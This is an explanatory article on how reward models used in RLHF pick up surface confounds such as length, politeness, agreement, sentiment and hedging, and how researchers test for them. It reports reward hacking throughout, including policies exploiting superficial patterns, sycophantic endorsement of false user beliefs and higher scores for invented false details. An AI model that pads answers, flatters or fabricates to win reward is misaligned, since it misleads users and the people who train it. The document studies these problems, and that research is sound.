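# Confound directions in reward models: testing for length, politeness, agreement, sentiment and hedging

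## What a reward model is and how surface features enter its score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model, called the policy, writes answers and an optimiser shifts it towards answers with higher scores. The reward model scores these answers because people cannot rate millions of them during a training run.

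A reward model may give an answer a high score because it is long, polite, agreeable, cheerful or confident, even when its content is no better than that of a lower-scoring answer. These properties of the writing, rather than the content, are called surface features. A surface feature is a confound if it changes the score when the quality of the content stays the same. Researchers look for confounds by rewriting answers and scoring them again, by correlating scores with features of existing text, and by searching the model's internal activations for a direction that separates, for example, polite answers from blunt ones. These methods come from separate lines of work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and there is no standard, named set of tests.

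### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. An annotator, either a person or another language model, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. This is the chosen response, $y_c$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_r$. In the usual format, the annotator records only which response is better, without a score or reasons.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets it out, the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends on the difference between their scores:

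$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the chosen response scores 3.2 and the rejected one 1.2. The gap is 2 and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so the model gives an 88% chance that an annotator would pick the first response. The loss is 0.13. If the annotator had picked the other response, the loss would have been 2.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the annotator picked. Scores of 103.2 and 101.2 would give the same 88%, because a constant added to every score cancels. The level of real scores can therefore vary between datasets, and a negative score does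 not by itself mean that a response is bad. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented recipe for training a language model, one reward model's scores averaged −4.23 for the chosen responses and −8.41 for the rejected ones in a dataset of short dialogues, compared with 17.06 and 12.08 in a dataset of long chatbot answers.

The network that produces the score is usually a language model with its last layer swapped. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A reward model ends in a linear head, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes as

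$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector $h$ is the network's internal state at the last token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and response. In one widely used reward model with 8 billion parameters, $h$ has 4,096 entries. The vector $w$ is the reward direction, which is learned in training, and $b$ is a constant.

This formula already shows how a surface feature gets in. If a politer wording shifts $h$ by some vector $v$, the score changes by $w \cdot v$, and the change is zero only when $v$ is perpendicular to $w$. The head has no separate input for correctness and another for tone. Everything arrives in one vector and leaves as one number. (The layers that compute $h$ are not linear, so the shift from a politer wording need not be the same for every answer.)

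### What the optimiser does with the score

In RLHF proper, the policy's parameters change so as to raise the expected reward, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

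The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally the policy before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving, so a low $\beta$ means strong optimisation pressure.

The optimal policy for this problem multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose two answers have the same content and the same reference probability, but one scores 1 point higher merely because it is longer. The optimal policy writes the longer answer about 7 times as often as the shorter one when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. Training runs stop well short of the optimal policy, but the calculation shows why a confound with a small effect on scores can matter a great deal after optimisation.

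Best-of-N sampling selects for higher reward without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward were simply the length of the response, best-of-16 would return the longest of sixteen responses. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further from the reference model than best-of-N does.

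One reward signal used in production favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of putting these creatures into metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The investigators compared training outputs on the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality stood out, favouring the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Mentions also rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply, as in samples with it.

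### Where scalar reward models remain in use

A reward model that outputs a single number is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it alongside verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code, and rubric rewards, where a language model grades a response against explicit criteria. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest the policy itself grades responses against a rubric. *GLM-5* (2026) combines learned outcome reward models with rules and language-model judges. Its developers value the learned reward models for their low variance and efficient training, but acknowledge that a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them.

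*Rufus-Air* uses a Bradley-Terry reward model only in the final stage of training, after stages that rely on verifiers and a judge. The developers put it last to shorten the time spent optimising against a gameable reward, and they added a penalty on over-long answers. They also found that the reward model could not reliably assess prompts with complex constraints. The stage still raised the trained model's win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scalar reward models are still used to judge open-ended quality, which no program can check, and this is also where tone and length can most easily substitute for substance.

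### Five surface features, and when they count as quality

| Feature | What varies | Example of the feature without added value | Where it belongs to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words or tokens | Asked for the capital of Peru, an answer gives "Lima" and then two sentences on what a capital is. | A proof that spells out a step which the short version skipped |
| Politeness | Thanks, apologies, courtesies | "Thank you for this thoughtful question" comes before an otherwise identical answer. | A reply to a customer's complaint |
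| Agreement | Endorsement of the user's stated view | "You're right, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon." | The user is right |
| Sentiment | Positive or negative tone | "Great news: this drug has only three serious side effects!" | Encouragement for a nervous beginner |
| Hedging | Words that mark doubt | "Water probably boils at 100 °C at sea level." | A forecast, or a question on which the evidence is split |

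Existing test sets categorize surface features in slightly different ways. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses "independent of response quality". Some of its test pairs come from JudgeBiasBench, which has separate subsets for length, sentiment, sycophancy (endorsing a user's false belief) and assertiveness (roughly the opposite of hedging). *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) labels text for politeness and for dialogue acts such as apology and appreciation.

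The last column of the table shows why a correlation between reward and a feature does not establish a confound. Longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues from earlier studies that part of the link between length and reward is irreducible because it reflects real information. It also cites a finding that the reward of an uncorrected model stops rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. Features are also correlated with each other. Language models tend to write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate more, so a study that measures only length may also pick up hedging.

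A surface feature does not always shift the score in the expected direction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that several standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer responses on mathematical reasoning. A penalty on length is as much a confound as a bonus if the longer solution is equally good. Hedging is harder to test because the right amount depends on whether the answer is in doubt, so the tester must decide which of two answers should score higher before counting an error. Some of the problem with agreement comes from the labels, because annotators sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

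### A dataset that a word count can fit

Here is an invented training set of four pairs. Each response contains some number of correct facts, and every fact takes 20 words to state.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 3 facts, 60 words | 1 fact, 20 words | 2 |
| How do vaccines work? | 4 facts, 80 words | 2 facts, 40 words | 2 |
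| What causes tides? | 2 facts, 40 words | 1 fact, 20 words | 1 |
| Why did the Roman Republic fall? | 5 facts, 100 words | 3 facts, 60 words | 2 |

The annotators chose the more informative response every time. One rule that reproduces their choices sets the reward equal to the number of correct facts. Another sets it equal to the number of words divided by 20. Both rules give the same scores on these eight responses, so they have the same average loss of 0.17 and the same perfect accuracy. Any weighted average of the two does equally well. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore doesn't favour the first rule over the second.

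In a new pair of answers about the sky, one gives 3 facts in 40 words and the other pads 1 fact out to 120 words. The fact rule scores them 3 and 1, which gives the shorter answer an 88% probability of winning. The word rule scores them 2 and 6, which reduces that probability to 2%.

The link between length and label is weaker in real preference data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite counts from open preference datasets in which the longer response was chosen 56–63% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer response would beat chance by 6 to 13 percentage points without using the content. They add that reward models trained on such data amplify this imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward. The imbalance varies considerably between sources. In the data that the *Rufus-Air* developers examined, chosen responses averaged 1,055 tokens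 against 624 for rejected ones in a collection of votes on chatbot answers, but only 79 against 73 in the short dialogues.

The same thing can happen with hedging. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compared a reward model's margin (chosen score minus rejected score) with the difference in hedge words between the two responses. The rank correlation was initially 0.07, while the correlation with length was already 0.34. The hedge-word correlation rose to 0.26 after the model was trained on a control dataset whose chosen responses happened to be longer and more hedged. Correlations of this size leave most of the margin unexplained, but the increase shows that incidental wording in the training pairs can affect the score.

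### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a preference benchmark, which in the simplest case is the share of pairs where the chosen response gets the higher score. RewardBench was the first common benchmark of this kind. High accuracy doesn't always show which rule a model has learned. In the invented dataset, the fact rule and the word rule both reach 100% if the test pairs come from the same sort of source as the training pairs, with one fact for every 20 words.

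Benchmarks contain such cues. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in labelled text, detected length and formatting patterns that predict the label in the benchmark RewardBench 2. In the safety subset, the wording of apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00, so a model can get those items right without assessing the request.

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how style affects a reward model's scores. It uses pairs of correct and incorrect responses. A language model rewrote each response in three styles, which are short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect response has the richer style. The content is the same across splits, so a drop in accuracy from Normal to Hard comes from style.

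| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 9B, reweighted training data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

With ordinary training, Wang, Donoway and Murfet's model scored a respectable 77.4 on RewardBench 2 but below chance on RM-Bench Hard. They then reweighted its training pairs to reduce the reliance on style. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, while the average changed by half a point and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. The two models would therefore look nearly the same to someone who saw only the averages.

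Similarly, the smallest model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of strong open reward models, nearly matches the 8-billion-parameter version on Easy but trails it by 15 points on Hard. *SteerRM* (2026) describes many reward models as close to random on Hard.

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it does not test for politeness, agreement, sentiment or hedging. Splitting an existing benchmark takes less work and extends to any feature that can be counted. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) divides RewardBench into pairs where the preferred response has more of a feature and pairs where it has less, and reports accuracy on each group. However, the two groups contain different questions, so low accuracy on one group may only mean that its questions were harder. The responses within a pair also differ in content as well as style.

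## Experiments that change one feature and hold the content fixed

An experimenter can avoid the problems of a split benchmark by rewriting a single response to have more or less of one feature. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual pair. If the rewrite changes nothing else, any difference in score comes from the feature. But rewrites usually change something else too, and studies of this kind differ mostly in how they handle those extra changes.

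### Building and scoring a pair

The experimenter starts by choosing a feature and deciding what counts as more of it. For hedging, that could be an opening phrase that expresses doubt. A fixed template or a language model then produces the second version, so that "The answer is 42" becomes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42". A template changes only the words it inserts, which makes it the cleaner tool, but it works only for short additions. Features that run through a whole text, such as length or tone, need a language model to do the rewriting. (The reward-lens library ships with ready-made pairs, which serve for looking inside the model.)

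The next step is to check that the rewritten responses kept their content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to lengthen or shorten responses with filler, repeated sentences and paraphrase. They then trained a classifier to test whether each new version kept the meaning, and about 473,000 of 474,000 versions passed. The high pass rate could mean that GPT-4o-mini rarely changed the meaning or that the classifier missed changes.

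The reward model then scores both versions. If $y_i^{+}$ is the version with more of the feature and $y_i^{-}$ the version with less, the difference for pair $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

The win rate is the share of pairs in which $\Delta_i$ is positive, and the effect size is the average of $\Delta_i$. The win rate can be above 50% even when the average is negative. For example, if four pairs give differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −1.5, the win rate is 75% but the average is −0.3. It makes sense to report both, because best-of-N sampling depends only on which response ranks first, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gap. Reward models use different scales, so comparing effect sizes between them requires dividing each model's effect size by the spread of its scores.

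Both figures need a confidence interval. A win rate of 60% over 100 pairs has a 95% interval from just above 50% to about 70%, which barely excludes no preference. Over 1,000 pairs, the interval narrows to 57–63%.

Kim and colleagues instead counted how many ordinary preference pairs were length-biased. They changed the length of one response in each pair to match the other, and called the pair length-biased if the reward model's ranking reversed in more than half of the altered versions. With OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model from 2023, as the reward model, 47.43% of 49,861 pairs met this criterion. They had kept only pairs whose preferred response was clearly longer, so the figure applies only to that group. Any edit can also reverse the ranking when the two scores are nearly equal. Testing paraphrases of unchanged length would show how often that happens.

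### When the rewrite changes something else

A language model told to change only the tone of a text will often correct the spelling too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed rewriting twice. The model turns a positive response into a negative one, then turns that back into a positive one. The experimenter discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so spelling doesn't affect the difference between them.

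Here is an invented case in which a positive tone adds 0.3 to the score and misspellings subtract 1.

| Version | Tone | Misspellings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 4.3 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 5.0 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 5.3 |

The second rewrite scores 0.3 more than the first, which is the true effect of a positive tone. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would instead suggest that a positive tone lowers the reward, because the original scores 0.7 less.

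Reber and colleagues proved that the average over many responses is correct under two assumptions. Let $w$ be 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not, let $z$ stand for everything the rewriter never touches, and let $\xi$ stand for the side changes. The first assumption is that the side changes follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting. The second is that the reward splits into a sum, $A(w,z) + B(\xi)$. The expected difference between the rewrites is then

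$$\big(A(1,z) + \mathbb{E}[B(\xi)]\big) - \big(A(0,z) + \mathbb{E}[B(\xi)]\big) = A(1,z) - A(0,z)$$

The rewriter can therefore make different side changes each time, as long as their average effect on the reward is the same in both directions. The calculation fails when a side change affects the reward more in one version than in the other, for example if a misspelling lowers the reward more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

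One test of double rewriting had a known answer, because whether a film review begins with a vowel should make no difference to a reward model. The test added misspellings only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the share of misspelt words rose, both a plain comparison of the two groups and a single rewrite showed a growing penalty for an initial vowel, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. For example, one misspelt review scored −7.6, and its two rewrites both scored −5.6.

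The choice of method also changes the results for real reward models. For length, double rewriting gave much smaller effects than comparing existing long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of such comparisons. They also concluded that a reward model built to correct length bias in an earlier one was a smaller improvement than it had seemed. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

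Double rewriting can't remove a side change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. One answer in Reber and colleagues' sentiment data began with a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. The negative rewrite changed this to "unable to", and the second rewrite restored the original claim. The original scored 0.107, the negative rewrite 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109. Because only the negative version contained the factual error, the difference between the two rewrites' scores doesn't separate the effect of the error from that of tone. Some texts also have no tone to reverse. Two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective, and recommend reading samples.

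### Checking the reward model against human votes

Even a perfect pair needs a standard of comparison. A win rate of 50% is the obvious target, but people may have good reasons to like one version better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same pairs. They tested five features:

- length
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
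- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning language that validates the user's view
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

Each feature had 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real chatbot conversations, those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness concerned research on language processing. GPT-4o answered every question, rewrote its answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce the feature again. The two rewrites formed a pair, and three people voted on each pair. The researchers voted on the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

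Skew is the win rate of the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's. Averaged over four reward models trained on the same data, the longer version won 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Without the human votes, the jargon skew would look neutral, but it is more than twice the human rate. Lists won 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and miscalibration was only about 13%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% over the five features.

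The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A result for one kind of preference model therefore may not hold for another.

The human majority is a noisy standard. After Bharadwaj and colleagues set aside ties and split votes, the average voter agreed with the majority on length 71.9% of the time. With three voters this figure cannot fall below 66.7%, so unanimous votes must have been rare. By the same measure, a single human voter would have a miscalibration of at least 28% on length and 26% on sycophancy. The reward models' 40.6% on sycophancy is worse, but the gap is much smaller than if they were compared with zero.

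Some of the pairs differ in content as well as style. The instruction for vagueness told the rewriter to mention more topics without giving detail about them, so people who prefer the specific answer are responding to real information. The vagueness result is evidence of a flaw in the reward models, but not of a confound in the same sense as the length result.

The training data explain part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to counteract this by adding a feature to rejected responses and retraining the reward models on the new pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It clearly improved for vagueness (by 23 percentage points, with an interval from 9 to 36) and jargon (by 17 points, with an interval from 3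 to 31). For length it improved by 3 points, with an interval from an 18-point improvement to an 11-point deterioration. It got slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, but these changes were also too small to distinguish from noise.

Kim and colleagues also retrained a reward model on their pairs. On cases where people had preferred a clearly shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it went from usually choosing the longer response to choosing at about chance. Its average on RewardBench was 50.6%, also close to chance. The retraining removed a misleading cue, but the model had little other ability to recognise the better response.

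### Length and hedging when the right answer is known

Experiments that use questions with definite answers don't need human votes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test five reward models. For length, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times. They kept one correct solution per problem, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

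The reward model compares each version of the correct solution with the same incorrect solution. If length has no influence, the two versions should win equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins (%) | Verbose correct solution wins (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B (Qwen3) | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
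| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |
| AllenAI, 8B (Llama) | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, an older reward model, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% result comes from a preference for longer text, which the correct solutions happened to match. The four newer models penalise verbosity. Fein and colleagues call this an overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for long answers. In comparisons between a short wrong solution and a long correct one, the AllenAI model scored the wrong one higher 44% of the time.

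The test requires only that padding not make a wrong answer win. A reward model can still pass if it prefers the concise solution to the verbose one, for example because 477 words is too many for a school mathematics problem. The small model that expands the solutions may also introduce mistakes. A few faulty expansions could account for some of the smaller drops, but hardly for one of 25 points.

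The newer models penalize length, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference for it. They used open questions and an earlier generation of Skywork training data, so the task or the training could explain the difference. A length test on one kind of prompt evidently does not establish even the direction of the effect on another.

For the hedging test, let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the addition of an expression of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues set out this ranking for questions that the reward model is able to answer:

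$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A direct correct answer ranks highest, because hedging adds nothing when the answer is right. A hedged correct answer comes next, ahead of any wrong answer. A hedged wrong answer ranks above a direct wrong one because it gives the reader some warning.

The pairs used the template about not being entirely sure and four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the rate at which it beat a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

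The models also failed to follow the last part of the ranking, which places a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. On the same mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer in only 0.7–5.6% of cases. But on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

A penalty on hedging would be easier to defend if it disappeared on questions the reward model gets wrong. Fein and colleagues tested this by separating the questions each reward model got right without hedging from those it got wrong. In mathematics, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 100% of the time in both groups. The AllenAI model's preferences were easier to defend on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time on questions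 it got right and 23.5% of the time on those it got wrong.

They also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which level the reward model scored highest. The rank correlation between the preferred level and the model's own accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa.

The main hedging test uses a single first-person sentence admitting doubt, which may have a different effect from a "probably" or a "may" in the middle of a paragraph. Because the template leaves the answer itself unchanged, the test largely avoids the rewriting problem. Fein and colleagues then corrected these biases inside the models, and ran a separate test of agreement with users.

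### Searching for flaws without a list

In each of these experiments, a person chose the feature to test. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates that choice. Its program samples responses from several language models and scores them with the reward model. Another language model reads the responses and their scores, and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring ones. A rewriter then adds each proposed feature to existing responses, and the program measures the change in reward. It also asks a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better. A language model then generates variations of the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

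A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward and the judge prefers the version without it. Wang and colleagues ran the search on the Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, with prompts on 20 topics. They found 17 candidates in seven of the topics. Ten were statistically significant on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. Here are five of the 17, with the reward change for each of three rewriting models:

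| Added feature | Topic of the prompts | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 8–18% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 17–26% |
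| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50% |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 18–33% |

The search found triple spaces by accident, and a person would probably not have thought to test them. One sampled response contained a typo, so the first proposal was spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. The next variations were doubled words, which lowered it by 0.76, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces also raised the reward for most of the other topics, by as much as 2.37 for conspiracy theories, but lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails.

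The effect of ordinary formatting also depends on the topic. The reward model favoured lists in answers to requests for a how-to guide, but not in answers to a broad mixture of prompts. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a preference that is strong for some of them.

Prompted by the unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, the addition of specific false details about an event that never happened. More worryingly, this addition raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

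These pairs are less well controlled than those from double rewriting. To save money, the program normally compares an untouched original with a single rewrite, so any other changes the rewriter tends to make can affect the result. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone and checked whether three of them gave similar results. The results were similar for triple spaces, but for long bullet points the effect was 6.37 with one rewriter and 0.27 with another, and the candidate failed the significance test.

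Agreement between rewriters doesn't rule out a side effect they share. In one of the pairs on conspiracy theories, the original response is "I can't help with that." Adding the advice about distress lengthens it from 5 words to 18, despite an instruction to keep the length about the same. Some of the increase in reward may come from the extra length, or from how much room a bare refusal leaves for improvement.

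In trials with artificial biases, the program was less likely to propose a feature if very few or nearly all of the sampled responses had it. Finding nothing on 13 of the 20 topics is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no flaws on those topics.

### Politeness and sentiment

Reber and colleagues tested sentiment directly by applying double rewriting to film reviews and chatbot answers. For several reward models, the effect of sentiment was larger than a comparison of existing texts had suggested. The film reviews are a poor test of tone because changing a review's sentiment also changes what it claims about the film, as when "the worst movie" becomes "the best movie".

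The chatbot answers come closer to a test with fixed content, but rewriting them can still change the facts, as in the criminal justice degree example. Reber and colleagues print ten examples with their scores. The positive rewrite scored higher than the negative one in eight, tied in one and scored lower in one. The degree example alone accounts for 35% of the total difference. Ten examples are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much a few factual changes can contribute to an average. These reward models probably favour a positive tone, but the size of the preference remains uncertain.

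None of these five studies was designed to measure politeness, though the sycophancy pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues come close. In their example, the rewritten answer praises the user's "insightful question" but also endorses the user's view, so it mixes the effects of politeness and agreement.

The clearest evidence on courtesy is a by-product of the automated search. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with all three rewriters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gives the version with the phrase a 71% chance of being preferred. Wang and colleagues did not count this as a bias because the judge had no preference either way, but it is still a confound. The result covers one phrase, one topic and one reward model. A fixed template could test thanks and apologies in the same way while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

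## Studies of what reward scores track in existing text

Researchers can also measure features such as length or politeness in existing responses and see which features correlate with high scores. This avoids errors introduced by rewriting, and one dataset can cover dozens of features. Most of the evidence on politeness and emotional tone comes from such studies. But real responses differ in many ways at once, which makes the correlations hard to interpret.

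### Two ways a correlation can mislead

A hypothetical reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other. It scores 100 answers, half of them polite. The polite writers happen to be more careful, so 40 of the 50 polite answers are correct, compared with 10 of the 50 blunt ones. Polite answers average 1.6 points and blunt ones 0.4. The 1.2-point gap looks like a reward for politeness, although politeness has no effect on the score.

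A regression can remove the gap by comparing equally correct answers, but someone first has to label which answers are correct. Suppose the labeller gets one label in five wrong, at random. Among the answers labelled correct, 94% of the polite ones are actually correct, but only 50% of the blunt ones are. The polite answers therefore still score 0.88 points higher, and this difference appears in the regression as an effect of politeness. Quality is usually harder to label than tone, so a feature that tends to accompany quality will often look more important than it is.

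Pooling answers to different prompts can even reverse the direction of an effect. Here are invented scores for eight answers to two prompts:

| Prompt | Scores of polite answers | Scores of blunt answers |
|---|---|---|
| Write a message of condolence | 6, 6, 6 | 7 |
| Find the bug in this program | 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

Within each prompt, blunt answers score 1 point higher than polite ones. Across both prompts, polite answers average 4.75 and blunt ones 3.25, so politeness seems to add 1.5 points. This is because the condolence prompt has higher scores and more of the polite answers. The difference in scores between the prompts may itself mean nothing.

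### Regression with a baseline for each prompt

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, avoided the pooling problem by giving each prompt its own baseline. Their regression has the form

$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, f_\tau(i,j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$, and $f_\tau(i,j)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The baseline $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever raises or lowers all scores for that prompt, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the difference in score associated with having the feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

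Revel and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Those two qualities were the only intended targets of training; the other 17 features included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which was trained on this dataset. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without this training and 2.09 in the model with it. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without it and 0.81 with it. Scores in both models span about 14 points, so the figures are roughly comparable. Positive sentiment had one of the five strongest imprints in the model trained on the dataset.

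An imprint of 0.81 would give an eloquent response a 69% chance of beating a plain one with the same labels. This doesn't show that eloquence is a confound, because it may reflect quality that the coarse labels for helpfulness and harmlessness didn't capture. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses the same in 73% of pairs. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

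A more direct test of tone used another model to reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. After the rewording, the reward model agreed with the human choice on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Of the five relabelled features, only sentiment had a statistically significant link to the lost agreement. The odds of losing agreement rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen response became less positive, and by 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. (The article's prose has "chosen" in the second case too, but its notation refers to the rejected response.) Both results point to a weak preference for positive tone, since multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise a 10% risk to only about 11%.

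### Politeness, emotion and length among 84 features

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* covers far more features and separates what reward models learn in general from what they remember about particular pairs. The researchers trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, so that each pair appeared in 20 training sets and was missing from five. For each pair they averaged the probability that the trained models gave to the human's choice:

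- training memorisation, the average over models that had trained on the pair
- testing generalisation, the average over models that had not
- counterfactual memorisation, the first average minus the second

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, counterfactual memorisation is 0.5, and the models get the pair right only because they have seen it before.

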